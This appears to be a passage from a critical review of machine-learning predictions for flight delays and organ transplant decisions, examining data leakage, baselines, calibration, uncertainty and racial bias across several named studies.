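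Zhou also modelled how well a flight absorbs an earlier delay. A first model estimates the chance that the flight will recover at least as many minutes as its airline typically does at that airport. A second model uses that estimate, along with the schedule, weather and congestion, to predict whether the flight will depart late.

Nobody knows an aircraft's arrival delay until it lands. In Beltman and colleagues' data, only 42% of aircraft had arrived more than 90 minutes before their next departure. For the rest, a dispatcher making a prediction 90 minutes ahead would have to rely on an estimated arrival time. Beltman and colleagues also used passenger and baggage numbers, recent delays at the hub, and the latest start-up time from air traffic control. They trained a separate model for each of six moments, from 90 to 15 minutes before departure.

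Waiting for newer information reduced the average error only from 8.46 minutes at 90 minutes before departure to 7.37 at 15, partly because many delays arise at the last moment. From one forecast to the next, the error grew for about 46% of flights. Waiting may help more over longer periods. Sternberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of forecasts made 2 to 24 hours ahead, in which earlier forecasts had larger errors.

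### How the model learns

Most of these models consist of decision trees. A tree might first split past flights by whether the inbound aircraft is more than 20 minutes late, then by whether it has less than 50 minutes on the ground. The prediction for a new flight is the average delay of the past flights in its group.

A random forest grows many trees, each from a different random sample of the flights, and averages their predictions. Boosting methods such as XGBoost and CatBoost build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Beltman and colleagues compared a random forest, two versions of CatBoost and a neural network. At 90 minutes, their average errors ranged only from 8.20 to 8.46 minutes. The choice of inputs seems to matter much more than which of these methods is used.

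### How later information inflates the score

In a realistic test, the developer trains the model on earlier dates and tests it on later ones, using only inputs that would have been available when the forecast was due. If the developer splits the flights at random instead, flights from the same stormy afternoon end up in both the training and the test data, so the model is tested on an afternoon whose outcomes were already part of its training.

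Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Aeolus*, warn that random splits can inflate scores in this way, and they kept their own flights in date order. Two of their models had AUCs of only 0.600 and 0.623 for arrival delays. Those scores are well below FlightSense's, but the data and inputs also differ, so the split may explain only part of the gap. Their data covered only the first half of June 2024, so the test dates came a few days after the training dates. Schedules and weather would have more time to change if the test dates came months later.

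In FlightSense, Shelke and colleagues split the flights at random and acknowledge that this doesn't test the model on future dates. All the flights are from 2018, and the inputs include the month, the day of the month and the departure airport, so the model could learn that delays were heavy in Chicago on a particular date and apply this to test flights from the same date. They also calculated each route's and airline's average delay rate from the full dataset, including the test flights, and call this minor leakage.

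Two other inputs are a more serious problem because they contain information from after departure. One is the time in the air, which the American records give as the actual flying time. Nobody knows this until the aircraft lands, but Shelke and colleagues list it among the inputs known at scheduled departure. The other is the day's total rain and snow, which for a morning flight includes any that falls after departure.

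Beltman and colleagues were more careful and kept all flights from any one day on the same side of the split, so flights from the same stormy afternoon couldn't appear in both the training and test data. The test days were still scattered among the training days, so the main test doesn't show how well the model would perform in a new season. The historical data also contained actual arrival times and winds, whereas a dispatcher would have only estimates. This probably matters less, because the middle half of the errors in estimated arrival times spanned at most 6 minutes.

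Zhou's absorption model is trained on a label derived from the actual departure delay, which the final model also predicts, so the test is fair only if the absorption model never trained on the test flights. Zhou reports tuning the models only on training flights, but doesn't describe a split by date. The rule for finding an aircraft's previous flight requires that flight to have landed before the next scheduled departure. Taken literally, this excludes inbound flights that arrived too late for the next one to leave on time, which are the clearest cases of a delay spreading.

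Mas-Pujol and Delgado compared their models with earlier ones that used hindsight data (actual weather and final flight plans). The earlier models were better at predicting whether a flight would face a restriction (88% accuracy against 82%), but worse at predicting whether the cause would be an airport or congested airspace (84% against 87%). Flow managers base restrictions on forecasts, so the forecasts may be a better guide to their decisions than the weather that followed.

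### How good the predictions are

| Study | Data | Information needed | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beltman and colleagues | 286,000 flights from one airline's hub, 2020 to 2023 | Available 90 minutes before departure, apart from some estimates | Average error of 8.46 minutes | 9.51 minutes for the airline's existing model |
| Mas-Pujol and Delgado | About 200,000 flights by one European airline, 2018 | Available the day before | Average error of 9.58 minutes for flights with a restriction delay | 12.38 minutes without traffic and weather forecasts |
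| Shelke and colleagues | 7.07 million US flights, 2018 | Includes the inbound aircraft's arrival delay and some later data | AUC of 0.879 | 0.732 for the first version |
| Zhou | US domestic flights, June to August 2023 | Includes the inbound aircraft's arrival delay | AUC of 0.898 | 0.865 for XGBoost without the absorption estimate |

These results aren't comparable with each other, because the targets, flights and information all differ. Each has to stand against its own baseline.

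The new model from Beltman and colleagues reduced the average error by only about a minute, but it cut the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, from 18.62 to 11.91 minutes. That fits their claim that the model helps most with severe delays. The airline's existing model uses a moving average of past delays for the same flight series, and Beltman and colleagues call it useless on disrupted days.

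The comparison may make the new model look better than it is, though. The standard deviation of the actual delays, calculated from each model's root mean square error and R², is about 18 minutes for the new model's test flights and 20 for the old model's, which suggests that the two models weren't scored on exactly the same flights. The researchers had also removed delays they considered unpredictable, such as those caused by technical faults, and some of the flights with small delays. The test set has 33,532 flights, much less than a fifth of 286,000, so they apparently removed flights with small delays from the test data as well as the training data.

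Zhou's model was 89.2% accurate, but predicting "on time" for every flight would have been right about 77% of the time, because only 22.8% of the flights left more than 15 minutes late. The abstract gives 89.2% as the precision in identifying delayed flights, but in the detailed results it is the overall accuracy. At the same setting, 82.2% of the flights the model flagged were late, and it identified 67.0% of all the late flights.

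Predicting whether a flight under a flow restriction would have zero delay was especially hard. Mas-Pujol and Delgado's model was right 68% of the time. Since 69% of the restricted flights had a delay above zero, always guessing "above zero" would be right about as often, unless the test flights had a different mix. They attribute the weak result to missing information about when each flight would enter the congested area.

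None of the four studies reports how its model compares with a dispatcher's own simple estimate, which is probably the comparison a dispatcher would care about most. If a dispatcher can see that an aircraft will land an hour late, with 20 minutes of slack before its next flight, they already expect that flight to leave about 40 minutes late. A new tool that beats a model without data on the aircraft's location may not beat this estimate.

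### Why the spread matters

Suppose some passengers will miss their connection if their flight is more than 30 minutes late. Two forecasts give an expected delay of 20 minutes, with normally distributed errors. The first has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so 30 minutes is two standard deviations above the expected delay and the risk of missing the connection is about 2%. The second has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, so 30 minutes is only two-thirds of a standard deviation above and the risk is about 25%.

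A dispatcher can reasonably leave the plan alone with the first forecast, but with the second it may be worth loading extra fuel to fly faster or asking colleagues to look for seats on a later connection. If the costs are in the same proportion as in the reserve crew example, preparing is cheaper when the risk is above 20%. Someone who sees only "20 minutes" can't tell whether the flight's risk is that high.

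A series of yes-or-no models can give the whole distribution. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) does this for delays above 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 60 minutes. A flight can't be more likely to be more than 20 minutes late than more than 15, so if the separate models give 42% for 20 minutes and 40% for 15, the method lowers the 42% to 40%. The risk of missing the connection is then the probability of a delay above 30 minutes.

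Beltman and colleagues instead used the individual predictions of the 1,000 trees in their random forest. At 90 minutes, the actual delay fell within the range of these predictions for 76% of flights. The figure was only 7% for the version of CatBoost with the lowest average error, because its predictions were bunched tightly together. The researchers chose the forest partly for this reason, even though its average error was slightly larger.

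Even the forest's predicted spread looks too narrow. The middle half of its predictions for a flight spanned 5.29 minutes on average, which for a normal distribution means a standard deviation of about 4 minutes, but its root mean square error was about 12 minutes. In the connection example, a standard deviation of 4 minutes would give a risk below 1%, while 12 minutes would give about 20%.

This calculation is rough because the spread differs between flights and real delays have a long tail. The trees' disagreement also isn't the same as uncertainty about the delay. The airline would need to check the calibration of these probabilities before a dispatcher used them to decide on fuel.

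The forecasts also had a consistent bias. At 90 minutes, the model overestimated delays of up to 15 minutes by an average of 5.17 minutes and underestimated longer ones by an average of 9.68 minutes. Overestimates lead aircraft to carry unnecessary fuel, while underestimates make passengers more likely to miss their connections.

### When someone acts on the forecast

A test on past records leaves out the dispatcher's response to the forecast, and that response can change the delay that the model predicted.

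In a trial by Beltman and colleagues, flow managers gave one flight a slot that added 27 minutes just after its first forecast, and the predicted delay rose. The dispatcher then found a route around the congested airspace, which removed the extra delay, and the prediction fell again. A test that compares the higher forecast with the final delay will count that forecast as an error, even though it may have been a good estimate of the delay on the original route.

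Training on final delays creates a related problem. Mas-Pujol and Delgado note that their records already include the effects of rerouting and other countermeasures, and present this as an advantage because the model predicts the delay that flights will actually experience. But if dispatchers have usually kept a certain flight's delays short by rerouting it on busy mornings, the model will learn to predict a short delay. A dispatcher who trusts that prediction and doesn't reroute the flight could then get the long delay that rerouting used to prevent.

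They also suggest using the models to compare possible flight plans. In one example, a different route raises the predicted chance that a restriction will cause no delay. This is a sensible way to find options, but the records don't show what would have happened to the same flight on the other route, and past flights on that route may have flown on quieter days.

### Storms and other rare days

A forecast's average error over a year mostly reflects ordinary days, but forecasts are most valuable on days with long delays. Zhou compares the days with the highest and lowest average departure delays at Atlanta in summer 2023. Departures averaged 61.6 minutes late on 6 August, in heavy rain and mist, and 1.3 minutes late on 22 August, in clear weather.

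On the clear day, aircraft that arrived late typically made up between 2 and 25 minutes before leaving again. On the rainy day, they lost a further 5 to 25 minutes. A model trained mostly on ordinary days could therefore predict a recovery when the delay is about to get worse. Zhou calls this a natural experiment, which is too strong, because it compares only two days. Those days were chosen for their departure delays, and recovery is itself calculated from those delays, so the rainy day was almost bound to look worse.

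More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem if the event is rare enough. Beltman and colleagues had more than three years of flights, but still too few records of extreme fog for the models to learn its effect. They also dropped the longest 1% of delays, which left no delays above 97 minutes. Zhou's data cover only one summer, so they contain no winter storms.

A model's prediction can sometimes reflect a problem that isn't recorded in its data. In one of the trials by Beltman and colleagues, a fuelling team arrived late, the expected start-up time moved back, and the predicted delay rose with it. An airport-wide computer outage might affect the prediction in the same way, provided the systems that supply the start-up times are still working. But in the main test, the forecast was wrong by more than 45 minutes for 179 flights. Most of these errors had causes that were missing from the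 data or hard to predict, such as crew problems and missing passengers.

### From a tested model to a usable tool

Beltman and colleagues write that there is still "wide concern" about how to turn delay predictions into practical tools for airlines. They took a first step with two shadow runs, in which they applied the model to current flights without letting it affect operations. The runs covered 15 flights on two days in October 2023, which also tested the model on dates after its training data ended. The average error of the 90-minute forecasts was 5.7 minutes, and 12 of the 15 forecasts were too high.

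That is encouraging, but 15 flights are very few, and the researchers ask for more runs. The input data weren't available live, so they could evaluate the forecasts only afterwards. They also designed short messages showing dispatchers the factors behind each prediction.

Mas-Pujol and Delgado expect that users may find their combined display difficult because some of its numbers are conditional. For example, an expected delay of 5 minutes applies only if the flight faces a restriction and that restriction causes a delay. A planner who misses those conditions could badly misread the estimate.

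Shelke and colleagues went furthest towards a finished product, with a dashboard and a conversational assistant. They describe the dashboard's delay probabilities as calibrated but report no test of this. The probabilities may be too high, because during training the team gave each late flight 4.23 times the weight of a punctual one, which normally raises predicted probabilities. Without a correction, the 70% that marks a "high" risk on the dashboard would correspond to a real risk of roughly 36%.

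The assistant, built on Amazon's Nova Micro language model, answers questions such as whether a flight from New York's JFK airport will be late tomorrow. Before the developers connected it to weather data, it made up the weather. It can now look up conditions at ten airports, but its "forecast" function returns recent weather even for questions about a future date.

The assistant's percentages don't come from the tested model either. The assistant is instructed to start from the overall delay rate of 19% and multiply by fixed factors, such as 1.25 for an airport with frequent delays, 1.20 for strong wind and 2.10 for snow, up to a limit of 85%. For JFK in strong wind, that gives 28.5%. The developers' example gives 44% for JFK in a 35.3 mph wind, which would require further factors, such as heavy rain and a peak-hour departure. A late inbound aircraft multiplies the estimate by only 1.30,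 although the previous flight's arrival delay was the strongest predictor in the tested model. The model's AUC of 0.879 is therefore not evidence that the assistant's answers are good.

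## Transplant predictions tested on past records

Some transplant models predict what clinicians will do with an organ, and others predict what will happen to the patient, which is harder. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, built both kinds from American heart transplant records for a simulator that tests allocation rules. Their model of whether a centre accepts an offered heart had an AUC of 0.895. Their model of how long a transplanted heart lasts had a C-index of 0.600, meaning that it put 60% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both measures.

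The acceptance score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers split the offers at random, so offers of the same heart could appear in both the training and the test data. But the gap is large, and it affects what each tool is good for. An acceptance model might help an organ procurement organisation (OPO) find a taker quickly, but it can't be used to judge whether a surgeon would be wise to take the organ.

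### Will this centre accept this kidney?

Martinez and colleagues, at Microsoft and the United Network for Organ Sharing (the non-profit that has long run the American matching system), started with 218 million kidney offers. They removed the offers that OPOs had bypassed and those that came after the final acceptance, which left 14.2 million.

The researchers trained the models on earlier offers and tested them on the final year, which began in June 2021. The inputs were mostly standard facts such as the donor's age and the patient's years on dialysis. The researchers left out the patient's position on the match run because they wanted to know who would accept an offer regardless of where the current rules ranked them.

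The main difficulty is that centres accept only about one offer in a hundred. Take a hypothetical model with 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of the offers that centres accept, and 95% specificity, meaning that it leaves 95% of the refused offers unflagged. Out of 10,000 offers, suppose centres accept 100 and refuse 9,900:

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
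| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%. The model wrongly flags just 5% of the refusals, but there are so many refusals that the wrong flags outnumber the right ones. If centres accepted 6,000 of the 10,000 offers, the same model would flag 4,800 acceptances and 200 refusals, and 96% of its flags would be right.

For this reason, Martinez and colleagues judged their models by average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds, from strict to lenient. Random scoring would get about 0.01, roughly the acceptance rate. A simple logistic regression got 0.0645 and XGBoost got 0.0907. Adding travel information, such as the number of commercial airports within 50 miles of the OPO, raised XGBoost's score to 0.0940. Training on an artificially balanced mix of acceptances and refusals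 made no difference on the test year.

When the researchers compared ways of balancing the data within the training years, average precision was about 0.145 even without balancing. It fell to 0.0907 on the later year, which suggests that the model had become outdated. National kidney allocation rules changed in March 2021, so most of the training offers were made under the old rules and all of the test offers under the new ones. The researchers mention this change as a possible cause, along with the pandemic and a growing number of donors whose kidneys are hard to place.

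They also checked whether the model worked equally well for Black and white patients. Centres accepted about 1% of offers for both groups, but when the model predicted an acceptance, it was right 39.8% of the time for white patients and only 25.5% for Black patients. At the setting they used, the model found very few of the acceptances in either group. Their percentages imply that it correctly predicted about 70 for Black patients and 120 for white patients, out of nearly 7,000 in each group. The difference is probably too big to be chance, but it describes only a small part of the data.

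The model didn't correctly predict any acceptances for patients under 18, and Martinez and colleagues suggest that children may need their own model. The result is weak evidence for this, because the test year had only about 100 accepted offers for children and the model found little more than 1% of acceptances overall. Even if it worked as well for children as for adults, it would have found only one or two.

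Using such a model to reorder the match run also raises a fairness problem that better accuracy wouldn't solve. The researchers roughly estimate that a precision of 20% would mean placing a kidney in about five offers. But making those five offers first might mean skipping a child, or a patient whose antibodies rule out most donors, whom the rules deliberately put near the top.

### How long will the search take?

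Martinez and colleagues suggest predicting whether anyone will accept the kidney early in the match run, which is easier. Pollack and colleagues predicted this in their study of out-of-sequence allocation, where early acceptances made up about two-thirds of the test cases.

Berry, Görgülü and colleagues (2025) predicted how many offers a kidney would need before it was accepted, in *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*. An organ procurement organization (OPO) could use this prediction to decide how many centres to contact at once with the same deadline. Contacting too few adds hours to the kidney's placement, while contacting too many means staff at several centres study an offer for a kidney that then goes to a higher-ranked patient.

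The researchers used records of 16,408 donors from February 2018 to August 2019, and their best model had a C-index of 0.882. In a simulation, using its predictions to choose the batch size cut the average delay from 17.37 hours to 1.59. Presumably much of that reduction comes simply from contacting centres in batches, which doesn't require a prediction.

The inputs may also reveal part of the answer. They include the average, lowest and highest values of measures like age and waiting time among the kidney's potential recipients, whom Berry and colleagues describe as the patients "to whom the kidney was offered". If so, the values for a kidney that the third patient took come from three people, while those for a kidney that went to the 900th come from 900 and have a much higher maximum on almost every measure. A model could infer from this how long the search had lasted. At the start of a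 real search, an OPO would have to calculate these values from the full list of candidates, and the score might be lower.

### Will anyone accept this heart?

Before offering a heart, an OPO must decide whether to order a coronary angiogram, which is an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and whether to repeat the ultrasound scans. These tests can delay the recovery of the donor's other organs, and there is little point in doing them if no centre will want the heart.

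TOPHAT (Tool to Predict Heart Acceptance for Transplant) is a web calculator described in *Prediction of donor heart acceptance for transplant and its clinical implications* (2023). Wayda, Weng and colleagues built it from data on 4,130 potential donors at eight American organ procurement organizations between 2015 and 2020. The version in that study uses 18 facts about the donor, including age, cause of death, blood type, diabetes and the heart's pumping strength. It uses no information about the recipient.

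The developers trained three types of model on a random half of the donors and tested them on the other half. A random forest did best, with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for each of the two regression models. Its accuracy was 82%. Always predicting acceptance would have been right about 60% of the time, since centres accepted 59.8% of the hearts.

When a measurement had several values, Wayda and colleagues used only the one from the start of donor care. They left out the angiogram result because OPO staff usually don't have it yet when they would use the tool. They couldn't test TOPHAT on donors from other OPOs because no other large dataset had the same detail. They also excluded donors who were declared dead after their hearts stopped, and recommend against using the tool for such donors.

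A random split can't show whether the tool still works after practice changes, as it did between 2005 and 2020. In national records from those years, hepatitis C, cocaine use and mildly weak heart pumping became less of an obstacle to acceptance, while older age became more of one.

A low TOPHAT score doesn't necessarily mean a bad heart. Centres accepted 63% of hearts from donors with blood type O but only 31% from those with type AB, because a type AB heart normally has to go to a type AB patient, and there are few of them. The effect of donor age is more debatable. Being 50 or over cut the odds of acceptance about tenfold, even after adjustment for related risks. This seems excessive to Wayda and colleagues, because donors of that age supply about a fifth of heart transplants in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. TOPHAT learned from American decisions, so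 it also gives older hearts lower scores.

It could also make its own predictions come true. Centres took only 12% of hearts from donors who had a high risk of coronary disease and no angiogram. Some of these donors may have had healthy arteries, but nobody checked. Staff sometimes skip the test because they already expect a refusal. If a low TOPHAT score leads an OPO to skip the angiogram, centres will have another reason to refuse, and the next version of the model will learn from that refusal.

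### Why do two centres give different answers?

An earlier project tried to find out what was driving clinicians' decisions. Qin, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making*, developed iTransplant and applied it to 190,525 American liver offers. It starts with a list of criteria that clinicians are known to consider, such as the donor's age, the distance to the donor and how sick the patient is. Each criterion gets a weight, and the weighted values add up to a score, *s*:

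chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73% and −1 gives 27%. Ordinary logistic regression works the same way but uses the same weights for every patient. In iTransplant, a neural network computes the weights from the patient's data, and a clinician can then read them.

At one centre, for example, clinicians appeared more willing to take livers from further away for a group of patients in which 62% had liver cancer but otherwise fairly mild liver disease. This makes medical sense, because earlier research found that such patients cope better than others with a liver that has spent longer on ice.

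iTransplant had an AUC of 0.895 on data from ten centres, compared with 0.794 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.899 for a neural network without readable weights. Qin and colleagues also tested the weights by changing one fact at a time and checking whether the prediction moved in the direction the weight implied. It did in 85% of cases, compared with 46.8%, no better than chance, for the neural network with a standard explanation tool added afterwards.

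The researchers then trained iTransplant separately on two centres with similar acceptance rates. The two versions gave almost the same average chance of acceptance, but their predictions for individual offers differed by an average of 11 percentage points. In one case, a very sick 38-year-old was offered a liver from a 53-year-old donor. The first centre's model put the chance of acceptance at 72%, and the second centre's model put it at 21%. The researchers picked this case because the disagreement was so large, so it isn't typical.

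Those percentages are also less accurate than they look. iTransplant ranked offers very well, but its probabilities fit the outcomes less closely, as measured by log-likelihood, than those of a random forest and a simpler local regression.

A more questionable assumption in iTransplant is that clinicians consider only the immediate benefit of the organ being offered. If a surgeon refuses a mediocre liver because a better one will probably come along next week, the refusal would have to be modeled as a dislike of something about the liver.

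### Should this patient accept or wait?

A model that accounts for waiting has to predict several outcomes. The University of Oxford's *Transplant* project is developing such models for kidneys, using 20 years of data from the UK Transplant Registry. They predict whether a patient will get a transplant or will first die or leave the waiting list, and how long the patient and the graft will survive after a transplant.

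These are competing outcomes, because a patient who dies on the list can no longer get a kidney. It's easy to get the arithmetic wrong. Suppose that in each year, 40% of the patients still waiting get a transplant and 20% die or become too sick. Out of 100 patients:

| | Transplanted | Died or too sick | Still waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Year 2 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
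| Total | 56 | 28 | 16 |

So 56% have a transplant within two years. A common shortcut is to treat patients who died as if researchers had lost track of them and they might still get a kidney. That gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. The same shortcut puts the share who die or become too sick at 36%. With the 16% who are still waiting, the total is 116%.

Using the shortcut can change the decision. Lentine and colleagues report five-year graft survival of about 64% for kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or more and about 85% for those below 20%. If the patient in this example accepts a high-KDPI kidney today, the chance of a transplant that lasts five years is about 64%. If the patient waits, at most 72 in 100 such patients will ever get a kidney, even if everyone still waiting after two years eventually does. Multiplying 72% by 85% gives 61%, so accepting is slightly better even if every later kidney has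 a KDPI below 20%. With the shortcut's estimate, also 64%, the calculation would be (64% + 16%) × 85%, or 68%, and the patient would wait.

The waiting-list rates here are invented, and a patient who could wait safely for years might well do better to refuse the transplant. A real tool also has to account for how long and how well the patient would live with or without a transplant.

The Oxford tool lists the factors behind each prediction so that clinicians can compare them with their own view of the patient. It also estimates its own uncertainty, to separate recommendations clinicians can rely on from those that need a closer look. The team is now testing the models on registries from the United States and from Australia and New Zealand. This should be a demanding test because the value of waiting depends on how many organs a country has and how it allocates them. Even if a model assesses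 a kidney correctly, its recommendation could be bad in a country where the next offer comes much later.

The simulator by Anagnostides and colleagues applies similar reasoning to the whole waiting list. It gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years from it, comparing survival with and without the transplant. In the simulation, this did considerably better than the current US rules. But the gain depends on the graft survival model that scored only 0.600. Also, once the simulation departs from history, the real records no longer show how some patients would have fared. The researchers assumed that these patients stay stable, which is optimistic for people sick enough to need a new heart.

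### Is the organ itself any good?

Some models use information that the national registries lack, such as images of the organ or measurements taken outside the body.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* (Sharma, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) reviews several transplant predictions tested on past records. In one study, Ram and colleagues trained a model on CT scans of 100 pairs of donor lungs, scanned after removal. It predicted whether the lungs were suitable for transplant with an AUC of 0.89. Clinicians had transplanted some of the lungs that the model classed as unsuitable, and the recipients were 19 times as likely to develop chronic lung allograft dysfunction, a lasting loss of lung function, within two years.

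That would be a remarkable result if it held up, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 92. The scans probably contain something that the clinicians missed, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The review also covers InsighTx, a model for lungs on a machine that keeps them warm and ventilated while clinicians assess them. Its developers trained it on measurements of lung function and chemical markers of damage from 725 cases. It had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.85 on two separate test sets, and 0.90 for identifying unsuitable lungs. In later work, adding X-ray images raised the overall AUC from 0.88 to 0.94.

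In donation after circulatory death, doctors withdraw life support from a patient who isn't going to recover, and surgeons can remove the organs only after the heart has stopped and doctors have declared death. If this takes too long, low blood pressure and lack of oxygen damage the organs, and the surgical team leaves without them. A model that predicts the time to death could spare teams some of these trips.

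Past records suit predictions of time of death better than most, because the time of death doesn't depend on whether a surgeon wanted the organ. A model's prediction can therefore be checked even if the transplant never happened. However, records may be missing or less complete for donors for whom no team ever set out. A false prediction of a slow death could also lead a team to turn down organs that would have been usable.

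### Do the scores survive new patients?

Splitting records at random makes transplant models look more accurate than they are, as it did for some of the flight models. Sharma and colleagues describe an unusually clear example, in which Miller and colleagues predicted survival after heart transplants in 59,590 American adults. When they shuffled the records before splitting them, a random forest had an AUC of 0.893. When they used the same patients and type of model but trained it only on earlier transplants and tested it on later ones, the AUC was 0.657, so most of the apparent skill was lost.

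The second figure is close to what other researchers have found. Sharma and colleagues cite a pooled AUC of 0.65 from 12 studies of survival after heart transplants, compared with about 0.61 for an older scoring system. They suspect that the data limits accuracy. Registries lack many details that affect a transplant, such as what happened during the operation, and a better algorithm can't recover them.

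Scores can also fall when a model is used in another country. One model of survival after lung transplants had an AUC of 0.958 on the international registry used to build it and 0.852 at a Korean centre. In at least one apparent exception, a neural network with only nine inputs scored between 0.776 and 0.827 for heart transplant deaths across American and European registries and a group of Chinese patients. These scores are so far above the usual 0.65 that they need an independent check before anyone builds on them.

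According to the review, only a minority of published models have been tested on patients from a different place or period, and few studies report calibration. The missing calibration results are an especially serious problem for accept-or-wait tools. In the kidney example, accepting beat waiting by 64% to 61%, so an error of four points in either number could reverse the advice, and the error would not show up in the AUC.

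Sharma and colleagues also worry about bias in the data. Older formulas for estimating kidney function included an adjustment for race that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. Clinicians have since dropped these formulas, but the old estimates are still in the records that developers use to train heart and lung models. They add that few studies consistently report how well their models work for men and women separately, and that most of the data come from North America and Europe.

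### The outcomes nobody sees

The biggest problem with these records is that they lack outcomes for refused organs, which better validation would not fix. Researchers can look up what happened when clinicians accepted an organ that a model would have refused, as Ram and colleagues did with the lungs, but there is no outcome to check when a model would have accepted an organ that every centre refused. Past records can therefore help to show that centres should have been more careful with certain organs, but they are much worse at showing that centres should have accepted organs they refused. A tool meant to get some of the thousands of kidneys that go unused each year transplanted needs this second type of evidence.

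Organs that one centre refuses and another accepts offer a partial way around this. In *Donor heart selection* (2007), Khasati, Machaal and colleagues studied 93 British hearts that were transplanted between 1998 and 2003 after at least one other centre had refused them on medical grounds. They compared these with 723 others that no centre had refused on those grounds. The patients in the two groups were similar, and the researchers found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days of the operation.

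So at least some of those refusals were probably unnecessary. But 93 patients are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the hearts weren't a random sample of refused ones, because a second team had judged each one good enough for a particular patient. The comparison leaves out the hearts that no team accepted, which may have been much worse.

Researchers can also study the patients instead of the organs. Adam, Bermea and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transplantation*, used American registry data on hearts, livers and lungs and found that refusing an offer was associated with shorter patient survival for all three. Centres may be refusing too many offers, but the association could also arise because sicker patients, and those who are hard to match, get more offers that their surgeons are right to refuse. Statistical adjustment can account for differences recorded in the registry,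 but not for anything the surgeon saw and nobody recorded.

The same gap affects predictions of what would happen if centres behaved differently. Anagnostides and colleagues found that allocation became much more efficient in their simulator when centres refused fewer hearts. But they fitted their graft survival model only to hearts that surgeons had chosen to transplant, so the simulator may overestimate the benefit of accepting hearts that surgeons had refused.

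### Refusals and race

If clinicians treat offers differently depending on the patient, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. Adam and colleagues found that centres had significantly lower odds of accepting a liver or a lung when the patient was Black. The odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of refusal. For all three organs, the odds were higher when the donor and the patient were of the same race.

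The association doesn't establish that surgeons are prejudiced. Adam and colleagues also found that some Black patients were harder to match for clinical reasons, and that the scores used to rank patients for livers and lungs didn't account for this. A patient can therefore rank high on the list and still receive a series of unsuitable offers. Whatever the causes, Black patients end up with fewer transplants from the same number of offers.

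There may be a similar gap for hearts. HealthDay's *Heart Transplant Offer Acceptance Highest for White Women* (2024) reports on a study of 14,890 candidates by Khadijah Breathett and colleagues, in which offer acceptance was lower for Black patients than white patients and higher for women than men. For kidneys, the acceptance rates in Martinez and colleagues' test year were almost identical for Black and white patients, but these rates were not adjusted for offer quality or patient health.

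Adam and colleagues conclude that a new score will not make transplantation fairer if it does not account for the human decisions that follow it. This conclusion applies to much of the work on allocation algorithms. Suppose a better formula gives a group of patients 10% more offers, but their centres are 10% less likely to accept each one. The group would then receive 1.1 × 0.9, or 99%, as many transplants as before.

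An acceptance model could worsen racial disparities if OPOs used it to decide whom to call first. Where centres have been less likely to accept livers for Black patients, the model would predict more refusals for them, and an OPO in a hurry would skip them more often. Leaving race out of the inputs might not help much, because other data in the record, such as postcode and insurance type, are correlated with race.

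The same predictions might do more good if the centres used them. Wayda and colleagues suggest that a centre with a low acceptance rate could use TOPHAT to see whether it is refusing hearts that other centres would accept. A centre could also compare its own patients, using a model that accounts for the organ and the patient's medical condition but not their race. If the centre consistently refused organs for Black patients more often than the model predicted, it would have specific cases to review, though the pattern wouldn't prove that those refusals were wrong.

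## What users and patients say they need, and how it shapes the design

Many of the factors in a decision about an organ or a flight never appear in the records developers use, so researchers have to ask the people involved. Most of these studies are small and rely on volunteers. They can reveal problems that designers hadn't thought of, but not how common those problems are. People who volunteer to talk about AI or their own decisions may also be more enthusiastic or more worried than those who don't.

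### How UK surgeons decide on hearts and lungs

In 2022, Jenkins, Hardman and colleagues interviewed nine surgeons and ten coordinators from all six adult heart and lung transplant centres in the UK for *It's not necessarily science based* (2026). The coordinator, a specialist nurse, receives an organ offer, collects the information and phones the surgeon on call, who decides whether to accept it.

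These clinicians hesitated when details were missing. One coordinator complained that a donor form might list the donor as a "smoker" without recording what they smoked, for how long, or when they stopped. Another had seen summary forms that looked fine even though the full test report showed a problem. The clinicians also trusted some sources more than others. One surgeon used a heart that every other centre had refused, partly because his own centre's team was at the donor hospital and he trusted their assessment.

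Other influences had little to do with the organ. A coordinator said that tired surgeons sometimes refuse within three seconds of picking up the phone. One surgeon became much more cautious about donors with asthma after a patient did badly, although he knew the data suggested that such organs were usually fine. Another had noticed that colleagues accepted organs more readily when someone else would operate. Teams were also more cautious when intensive care beds were full or when they knew another centre had already refused the organ.

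Coordinators can also tilt the decision. One admitted to deciding whether an offer was interesting and then "selling" it to the surgeon.

A surgeon may refuse one donor heart because of its condition and another because intensive care is full. If the records list the same donor facts for both hearts, a model trained on those records can't distinguish the two kinds of refusal.

The participants described their decisions from memory to a trainee heart surgeon whom some of them knew professionally. The researchers encouraged them to talk about what they had seen others do, which probably made it easier to be frank, but it also means some of the accounts are second-hand.

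### What patients and the public say

*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 telephone interviews with kidney transplant patients at one German centre. A relative or other support person took part in 21 of the interviews. The paper's decision support tool estimates the risk that a transplanted kidney will fail within the next 360 days, so it helps with follow-up care, not organ offers.

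In 30 of the 36 interviews, participants trusted the doctor more than the tool with the final decision. In the other six, opinions were mixed. Most participants worried about losing the "human touch", and 31 said they didn't know enough about how such a tool works. Several wanted to look at the output with the doctor, on the same screen.

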